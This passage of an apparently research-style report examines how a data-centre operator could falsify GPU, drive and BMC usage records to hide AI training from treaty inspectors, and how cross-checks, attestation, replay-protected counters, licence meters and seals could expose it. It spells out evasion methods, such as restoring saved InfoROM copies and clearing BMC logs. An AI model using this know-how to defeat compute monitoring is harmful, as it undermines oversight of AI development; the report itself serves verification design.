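An operator could also bypass the driver and firmware by working on the board itself. Some businesses already have the necessary skills. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing NVIDIA's AI GPUs, mainly A100s and H100s, which US export rules prevent NVIDIA from selling there. One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 GPUs a month, and another charged about a tenth of a GPU's original price. Their services included diagnosing and repairing circuit boards and fixing faulty memory.

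Reading and rewriting a small flash chip is generally simpler than repairing an AI GPU, so these companies probably have the tools and skill to change an InfoROM. But they may not know its format or have a way to produce any secret code that the GPU checks. Reuters didn't report that any of them had altered usage records, and their customers had no obvious reason to ask for it.

One such company, at 500 boards a month, could alter the InfoROMs of the hall's 1,000 GPUs in two months if each alteration took as long as an average repair, though it might take far less time. The operator would still have to remove every GPU from its server and put it back, which is difficult to do unnoticed and risks damaging some of them.

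Some Chinese workshops also move the processor from an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, to a new board with 48 GB of memory instead of 24. The InfoROM belongs to the board, so a chip that had been used to train a model for six weeks could in principle end up on a board whose InfoROM holds a different history. An H100 processor would be harder to move because its memory sits in the same package, but the memory would then move with it. To detect a swap, the inspector would have to identify the chip as well as the board.

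### Destroying a record instead of rewriting it

An operator who can't forge a convincing total might instead make the record unreadable, which takes much less knowledge. To forge Time Run, the operator has to find the right bytes, choose a plausible number and make the checksum match, whereas almost any change to the wrong bytes will corrupt an InfoROM. NVIDIA's software has a specific warning for a corrupted InfoROM, and GPUs apparently often keep working after it appears.

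Records can be corrupted without tampering. NVIDIA's list of driver errors includes one for an InfoROM that has exceeded its wear limit, and a power failure during a write might leave a record incomplete. A few unreadable boards in a hall of 1,000 would therefore not prove tampering.

A few corrupted records wouldn't hide much computing. If the inspector treats every GPU with an unreadable record as having run for the full 90 days, five such GPUs could have done 10,800 GPU-hours of work, or 0.5% of what the hall's 1,000 GPUs could do in that time. To hide a training run on 100 GPUs, the operator would have to corrupt 100 records, and a tenth of the hall would appear to have developed the same rare fault within three months. Corruption is more useful to an operator who claims that a single event, such as a flood or an electrical fault, damaged everything at once.

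A dead drive has no readable write total, and a BMC that needs new firmware after a fault may lose its log. An operator can cause either loss deliberately, but doing so on hundreds of machines would attract attention. The attackers who used the iLOBleed firmware implant stayed hidden until they began wiping disks. Amnpardaz, quoted in The Record, called the wiping a blatant mistake because it made people more likely to discover the implant.

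### Ranking the records

The table below lists the records that are easiest to defeat first. Defeating a record includes changing what it already holds and preventing it from recording new use. No one has publicly demonstrated how to defeat the records in the last four rows, so the level of access given for them is an inference.

| Record | Lowest access known or likely to defeat it | Public evidence |
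|---|---|---|
| BMC event log | Administrator commands | Manuals document how to clear it, delete entries and add false ones |
| AMD's bad-page list | Administrator access to a debugging file | AMD's Linux driver includes the file |
| GPU aggregate error counts | Administrator commands | NVIDIA documents a reset before Ampere; on later boards, switching ECC off stops new errors from counting |
| Hard drive running time in SMART | Service equipment | Fraudsters reset it on many thousands of drives |
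| Hard drive running time in FARM, and serial numbers | Probably service equipment | Heise found altered drives, but the tools are unknown |
| GPU remapped rows | NVIDIA's flashing tool | *GPUThor* changed the InfoROM of one Ampere GPU |
| BMC power-on counter | Altered BMC firmware | Researchers installed altered firmware, but there is no known case of a changed counter |
| SSD persistent event log | Altered drive firmware, or possibly a flood of trivial commands from an administrator | None known |
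| SSD lifetime writes | Service tools or altered drive firmware | Hard drives suggest it is possible, but there is little evidence for data centre SSDs |
| GPU Time Run | An altered driver, or a rewritten InfoROM | None known |

The ranking would be different for an operator who can replace parts. Drives are cheap to replace, but 1,000 new GPUs would cost tens of millions of dollars, so the price of the board protects Time Run against replacement more than anything in its design does.

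Time Run may be at the bottom of the table largely because nobody has had a reason to attack it. Fraudsters reset the running time on hard drives because buyers check it before they pay. Outsiders have been able to read Time Run only since early 2026, and few buyers of used GPUs can know it exists. If buyers start checking it, sellers of heavily used H100s will have the same incentive to tamper with it that sellers of old Seagate drives have to reset theirs, and an H100 is worth far more than a hard drive.

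## Can tampering with the counters be detected or prevented?

An operator with the right tools may be able to rewrite any single record in a server. But the GPUs, the drives and the BMC keep separate records, on different chips running different firmware, so hiding six weeks of computing usually means rewriting several of them. If the operator misses one, an inspector who compares the records may notice the mismatch. Comparing records is the main way to detect tampering on existing machines. Preventing tampering would require changes to the GPU's firmware or hardware, and most of the proposed changes haven't been built yet.

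### Comparing records from different devices

A GPU's driver can't be loaded while its server is off, so Time Run shouldn't rise by more than the drives' power-on hours between two visits. The table lists this and other comparisons an inspector could make.

| Comparison | What genuine records should show | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Time Run and drive power-on hours | Time Run rises by no more than the drive hours | A replaced drive, or one that leaves out time in a non-operational state |
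| BMC start events and drive power cycles | One start for each power cycle | A full event log, or a technician who pulled out a drive and put it back |
| Drive wear and data written | Both rise together | Small, scattered writes, which wear out flash faster |
| Serial numbers and an earlier inventory | The same parts | Repairs |

The wear comparison is the least precise. Suppose a drive rated for 14,000 TB of writes reports 310 TB written but 12% of its life used. That much wear would normally take about 1,700 TB of writes, so someone may have lowered the write total. High write amplification could also explain the gap, unless the drive's separate count of data physically written to flash is low too.

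#### A single altered figure

Suppose the operator declared that the hall was off for 90 days but ran it from day 23 to day 64. The operator then uses equipment that can set a drive's power-on hours, as the used-drive fraudsters did, to subtract the run's 980 hours from every drive's total. The inspector finds the figures below in one server. The "expected" column includes one start on day 91, which the inspector needs in order to read the counters.

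| | First visit | Expected on day 91 | Found on day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive power-on hours | 6,900 | 6,900 | 6,900 (altered) |
| Drive power cycles | 41 | 42 | 43 |
| Data written to the drive | 310.0 TB | 310.0 TB | 311.8 TB |
| GPU Time Run, in hours | 6,500 | 6,500 | 7,460 |
| Starts in the BMC log since the first visit | – | 1 | 2 |

Only the altered figure matches the declaration. If that figure were genuine, the GPU would have had its driver loaded for 960 hours while the drives beside it had no power. The drive would also have received 1.8 TB during the inspection, which the inspector would probably have noticed. If the drive keeps dated snapshots of its totals, they would show the power-on hours climbing to about 7,880 and then falling, which never happens with an unaltered counter.

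The comparison works much less well if the operator alters Time Run instead. Suppose the operator had declared the hall on but idle, and had lowered Time Run so that it rose by only 50 hours. The drives would show 2,160 hours and the GPUs 50, as they might if the hall really had been idle and the driver rarely loaded. A dishonest operator wants a low Time Run figure, and one that is too low never conflicts with the drive hours. The inspector would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as memory errors or unexplained writes.

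#### A consistent set of alterations

After the inspector's first visit, a more careful operator would save a copy of every GPU's InfoROM and every BMC's event log, then remove and store the inventoried drives. The operator would then train a model for 41 days using other drives. Afterwards, the operator would write the saved InfoROM copies back to the GPUs, rebuild the BMC logs by changing the clock, and return the original drives. On day 91, every figure would be within a few minutes of the "expected" column, and every serial number would match.

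Comparing these records with each other would not expose the run, because nearly all of them are genuine records from before it. The operator doesn't need to understand the InfoROM's format, since the old copy already has a correct checksum.

Nobody has publicly shown that this works with Time Run, and newer GPUs might reject the old copy. The plan also fails if the BMC has a power-on counter, because that counter would still include the 980 hours unless the operator had also altered the BMC's firmware.

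If a GPU replaced a faulty row of memory during the run, restoring a copy of the InfoROM saved before the run would remove the record of that replacement, and the GPU would presumably start using the faulty row again. An inspector who tested the memory might find the fault, but it would look much like a new one.

#### Repairs and replaced parts

Mismatches also occur without tampering. A GPU replaced under warranty has its own Time Run and error counts, and a new main board may have a BMC with an empty log. A repair can also make hardware look altered. According to NVIDIA, the memory-channel repair on certain Hopper GPUs causes attestation failures with drivers older than version 550.127.05.

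Mismatched hours on two servers are unremarkable if there is a repair order for each, but if all 125 servers have the same mismatch, the operator needs a better explanation. An agreement could also require the operator to record a part's counters when removing it from a server, and the replacement's counters when installing it. The inspector could then add the two parts' hours together.

### Counters that can only rise

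The restored copies pass inspection because ordinary flash memory can store an old value as easily as a new one. A monotonic counter, by contrast, can only increase, and it keeps its value without power. O'Gara and colleagues discuss how engineers could build one into an AI chip, for example to count every arithmetic operation the chip has ever done.

The main practical difficulty is that flash is slow to write and wears out. A memory cell that survives 100,000 rewrites would wear out in 28 hours if the count were saved every second, but would last more than 11 years if it were saved every hour. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the running count in SRAM, which is fast but loses its contents without power, and copying it to flash periodically, for example once an hour. If the power failed, a capacitor would supply enough energy to save the latest value.

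An operator might disable the capacitor and cut the power just before each hourly save. O'Gara and colleagues mention another option, which is to round the count up each time the chip starts. If each start added an hour, the operator would gain nothing by cutting the power early. However, this would also overstate honest operators' use, since a GPU that restarted ten times would show up to ten hours of use that never happened.

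#### Why a signature is not enough

An operator who can write to the flash can still put back last month's value (a replay attack). Having the chip sign each saved value doesn't prevent this, because the old value also has a valid signature.

The remedy is storage that rejects old messages. One common form, the replay-protected memory block, is a standard feature of phone storage and an optional one in NVMe drives. It works as follows:

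1. The storage and the processor that uses it share a secret key, and the storage counts the writes it has accepted.
2. To save a value, the processor sends it with the current write count and a code calculated from both using the key.
3. The storage checks the code and the count, saves the value and raises the write count by one.
4. If someone resends an old message, its write count is out of date and the storage rejects it.

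When the processor reads the value back, it includes a fresh random number in its request, and the storage has to use that number in its authenticated reply. An operator therefore can't replay an old reply.

Fuses on the chip are another option, since a blown fuse is hard to restore. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each step of a count, but only for rare events, because a chip has room for few fuses. A GPU with 100 spare fuses that burned one for every 500 hours of running time could cover 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of continuous use. But fuses alone would be a poor replacement for Time Run, because an operator could run the GPU for 400 hours, restore the old copy of the detailed count, and repeat this without ever reaching the next fuse.

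#### A usage meter with licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a meter that avoids this problem. The firmware would stop a GPU from working unless a regulator had licensed it. Each licence would be a small signed file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 GHz. The meter would count down while the GPU runs, and the GPU would halt when the count reached zero.

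Each licence has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has already used. Petrie suggests recording the used numbers in spare fuses, of which a chip might have tens or hundreds. If each licence used one fuse and lasted a week, 100 fuses would run out in under two years, so the regulator would have to issue larger allowances. The chip doesn't store a partly used allowance when the power goes off, so the owner loses what was left and nobody can restore an old meter reading.

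Clock cycles measure running time rather than work, so an inspector would learn no more about training from this meter than from Time Run. But the meter would create a record outside the hall. The regulator knows how many cycles it has licensed for each GPU, and the GPU can't have run for longer than that unless somebody defeated the mechanism. An operator could still stockpile licences before a declared shutdown. Petrie therefore suggests that before issuing more licences, the regulator require a signed statement from the chip that it has used its previous ones.

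### What attestation proves

Attestation lets an inspector check a GPU's firmware without trusting the server it sits in. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the process works roughly like this:

1. The inspector generates a random number and sends it to the GPU through the host.
2. A processor inside the GPU collects hashes of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and signs them together with the random number. The private key never leaves the chip.
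3. The inspector checks the certificates that link the chip's key to NVIDIA, and confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them.
4. The inspector checks the signature and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
5. The inspector compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, found 64 such hash records in each report. These records can't usefully include a running total such as Time Run. Its hash would change every second and differ on every board, so NVIDIA couldn't publish a correct value to compare it with.

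NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of the check, including the driver and firmware versions, the GPU's model and unique identifier, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging features are enabled, and whether the hashes match. It does not list running time, energy use or memory errors.

The check also leaves out the part of the driver that runs in the host's kernel. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed the check with a modified kernel driver loaded. A reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, so an owner has to check the kernel driver separately, through the server's main processor.

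A GPU can therefore pass attestation while its Time Run is false, because genuine firmware would still report an old total that the operator had restored. NVIDIA could also have the GPU sign its Time Run together with the inspector's random number. The next table shows what each measure would do about different ways of falsifying Time Run.

| What the operator does | Attestation of firmware | Signed Time Run reading | Replay-protected storage |
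|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the host display a false total | No help | Exposes it | No help |
| Installs altered GPU firmware and leaves it there | Exposes it | No help, if the altered firmware can use the key | No help |
| Restores an older copy of the total | No help | No help | Prevents it |
| Loads a driver that stops the GPU from counting | No help | No help | No help |

To deal with the altered driver, the GPU's own firmware would have to count time without waiting for commands from the host. Protecting those commands in transit would not be enough. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that someone who controls the host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands even in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts their contents.

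Attestation does help detect replaced parts. The signing key belongs to the chip, not the board, so an inspector who saves each GPU's certificate on the first visit can later confirm that the same chips are present. A different chip would fail this check even if it had a copied serial number or was mounted on the original board.

NVIDIA also supports attestation of BMC firmware on some servers, using a separate security chip to measure the firmware. This could reveal firmware that had been altered to leave events out of the BMC's log. It wouldn't reveal that an administrator had cleared the log with an ordinary command, because the firmware would still be genuine.

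### Does NVIDIA's monitoring software sign usage data?

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software for owners of large numbers of GPUs. Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. Owners choose whether to install it. A program on each server, called the agent, sends readings to an online service that NVIDIA runs.

In NVIDIA's description of the service, the GPU signs its integrity measurements, and a separate NVIDIA service checks them daily or on request. The agent collects the usage readings on the host and sends them itself, and NVIDIA doesn't mention the GPU signing them. The integrity checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the rest of the service also supports Hopper.

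NVIDIA lists readings that would interest an inspector: lifetime memory errors, replaced memory rows, GPU utilization, energy used since the driver last loaded, the time of the server's last start, and serial numbers for GPUs and drives. The list does not include Time Run or the drives' lifetime writes.

An operator could falsify these readings or stop sending them. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent identifies itself to the service with a token stored on the server. The token shows which account the data came from, but not whether the data are true. An administrator can stop the agent or remove its enrolment with one command. The agent's source code is public, so owners can check what it collects, but it is also easy to write a version that sends false figures.

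### Copies outside the operator's control

Even unsigned readings become harder to falsify once they have been copied outside the hall. If an outside store receives Time Run every day, an operator who wants to hide a run has to send false figures while the run is happening. Restoring an old copy on day 65 would be too late. Every later reading would also have to be consistent with the false ones.

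A hall sends no GPU readings when it is switched off or when it is secretly training with the agent disabled. The BMCs could help distinguish the two cases because they work on standby power. If each of the hall's 125 BMCs reported once an hour that its server was off, the store would receive 270,000 messages in 90 days. A week without messages from one server could be a network fault, but weeks without messages from all of them would justify a visit. Altered BMC firmware could still send false reports.

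Operators may not want to send detailed logs to a foreign government. They could instead send a daily hash of each log, with some random data mixed in so that nobody could guess the contents. At 32 bytes per hash, the whole hall would send 360 kilobytes in 90 days. The operator would hand over a log only if the inspector asked for it, and the inspector would recalculate its hash to check that nobody had changed the log since the operator sent the original hash.

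### Can the counters that GPUs already have be adapted?

GPUs also contain performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow. RAND's 2024 report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues, treats these as a possible starting point for compliance checks. According to the summary in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent between chips, and also measures power. Manufacturers could adapt these counters and add logic that enforces a licensed maximum. This would cost less than the alternatives because the circuits already exist.

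Ansari agrees about the cost but rates this option the weakest against an adversary. The counters are accessible through firmware interfaces, and their designers had no reason to protect them from the owner because they were meant for debugging. O'Gara and colleagues also note that users can directly control and reset performance counters.

Ansari compares it with two other designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a licence before letting its part of the chip work. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. This second design is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip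 down.

Ansari and RAND disagree mostly about who the operator is. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. Ansari seems right about operators who can reset a counter and have a reason to. But RAND also suggests adding new logic. If that logic stopped the owner from resetting the counters and saved them in protected storage, much of Ansari's objection would no longer apply.

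The estimates of how long this would take vary widely:

| Work | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware meter, proof of concept | 3 months |
| Petrie's firmware meter, more robust version | 6 months |
| Full on-chip mechanisms, development by leading chip companies | 18 months to 4 years |
| Widespread use of those chips | A further 4 years |

The last two figures come from a report by Aarne and colleagues that Ansari cites. If chip companies began in January 2027, protected chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie's estimates are much shorter because the design uses only features that chips may already have. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product documents that the H100 has them, though it is unclear how much protected memory is free. A firmware meter would also still be vulnerable to physical attack.

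### Evidence of physical tampering

No chip is likely to withstand every attack by a government that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari therefore argues that designers should make sure attacks leave traces an inspector can find (tamper evidence), instead of trying to make chips tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work on the same principle.

The protection needed depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware, which signature checks can largely address. A well-funded group might disturb a chip's voltage to make it skip a check. A state could open chips and edit their circuits with a focused beam of ions, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. A state could also plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which is a more serious danger because it would affect every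 chip produced.

Ansari's argument about scale doesn't apply to today's Time Run count, because an operator may be able to rewrite an InfoROM with a software tool or a cheap chip programmer. It would apply only if manufacturers moved the count, or the key that protects it, inside the main chip.

Tamper evidence suits inspections because the inspector doesn't have to find out what the operator computed. If the agreement forbids opening the enclosure, an opened enclosure is itself a violation. A tamper-proof design has to keep working against an attacker with years to experiment, and it may respond to tampering by destroying something. O'Gara and colleagues consider, for example, blowing fuses that hold essential settings and igniting a thin layer of explosive material. An accidental trigger could ruin an expensive GPU.

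One of their suggestions combines both approaches. The chip would calculate a key from tiny physical variations in its enclosure and use it to encrypt its stored data. Drilling into the enclosure would change those variations, so the chip could no longer calculate the key or read the data. The method needs no battery, so it would protect a GPU that had been switched off for months. An inspector who found an unreadable count would still have to rule out an ordinary fault.

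On existing GPUs, an inspector can look for signs of work on the board, such as fresh solder around the memory chip that holds the InfoROM. X-rays can show changes hidden under a component. Cutting through a chip and examining the cross-section under a microscope can reveal altered circuits, but it destroys the GPU. Replacing even the 44 randomly sampled H100s in the earlier example of Shavit's scheme would probably cost more than a million dollars, so an inspector would want to cut into a chip only after a cheaper examination had found something suspicious.

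Physical examination has a serious gap, because tampering does not always leave solder marks. Someone could use a software tool, and a technician can often rewrite a memory chip with a programmer that clips onto its pins. The inspector could use the same kind of clip to read the InfoROM directly. This would expose a false figure displayed by the host or the GPU's firmware, but it would not show that someone had restored an old copy of the data to the chip.

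If a hall is supposed to be off, sealing its power connections would be simpler than trying to detect or prevent tampering with the counters. The inspector could disconnect each rack on the first visit and put a numbered, tamper-evident seal over its power connection. An intact seal on day 91 would be good evidence that nobody had used that connection, whatever the counters showed. The operator could still move the GPUs to another building or bring in power by a different route, so the inspector would need to seal the racks as well.
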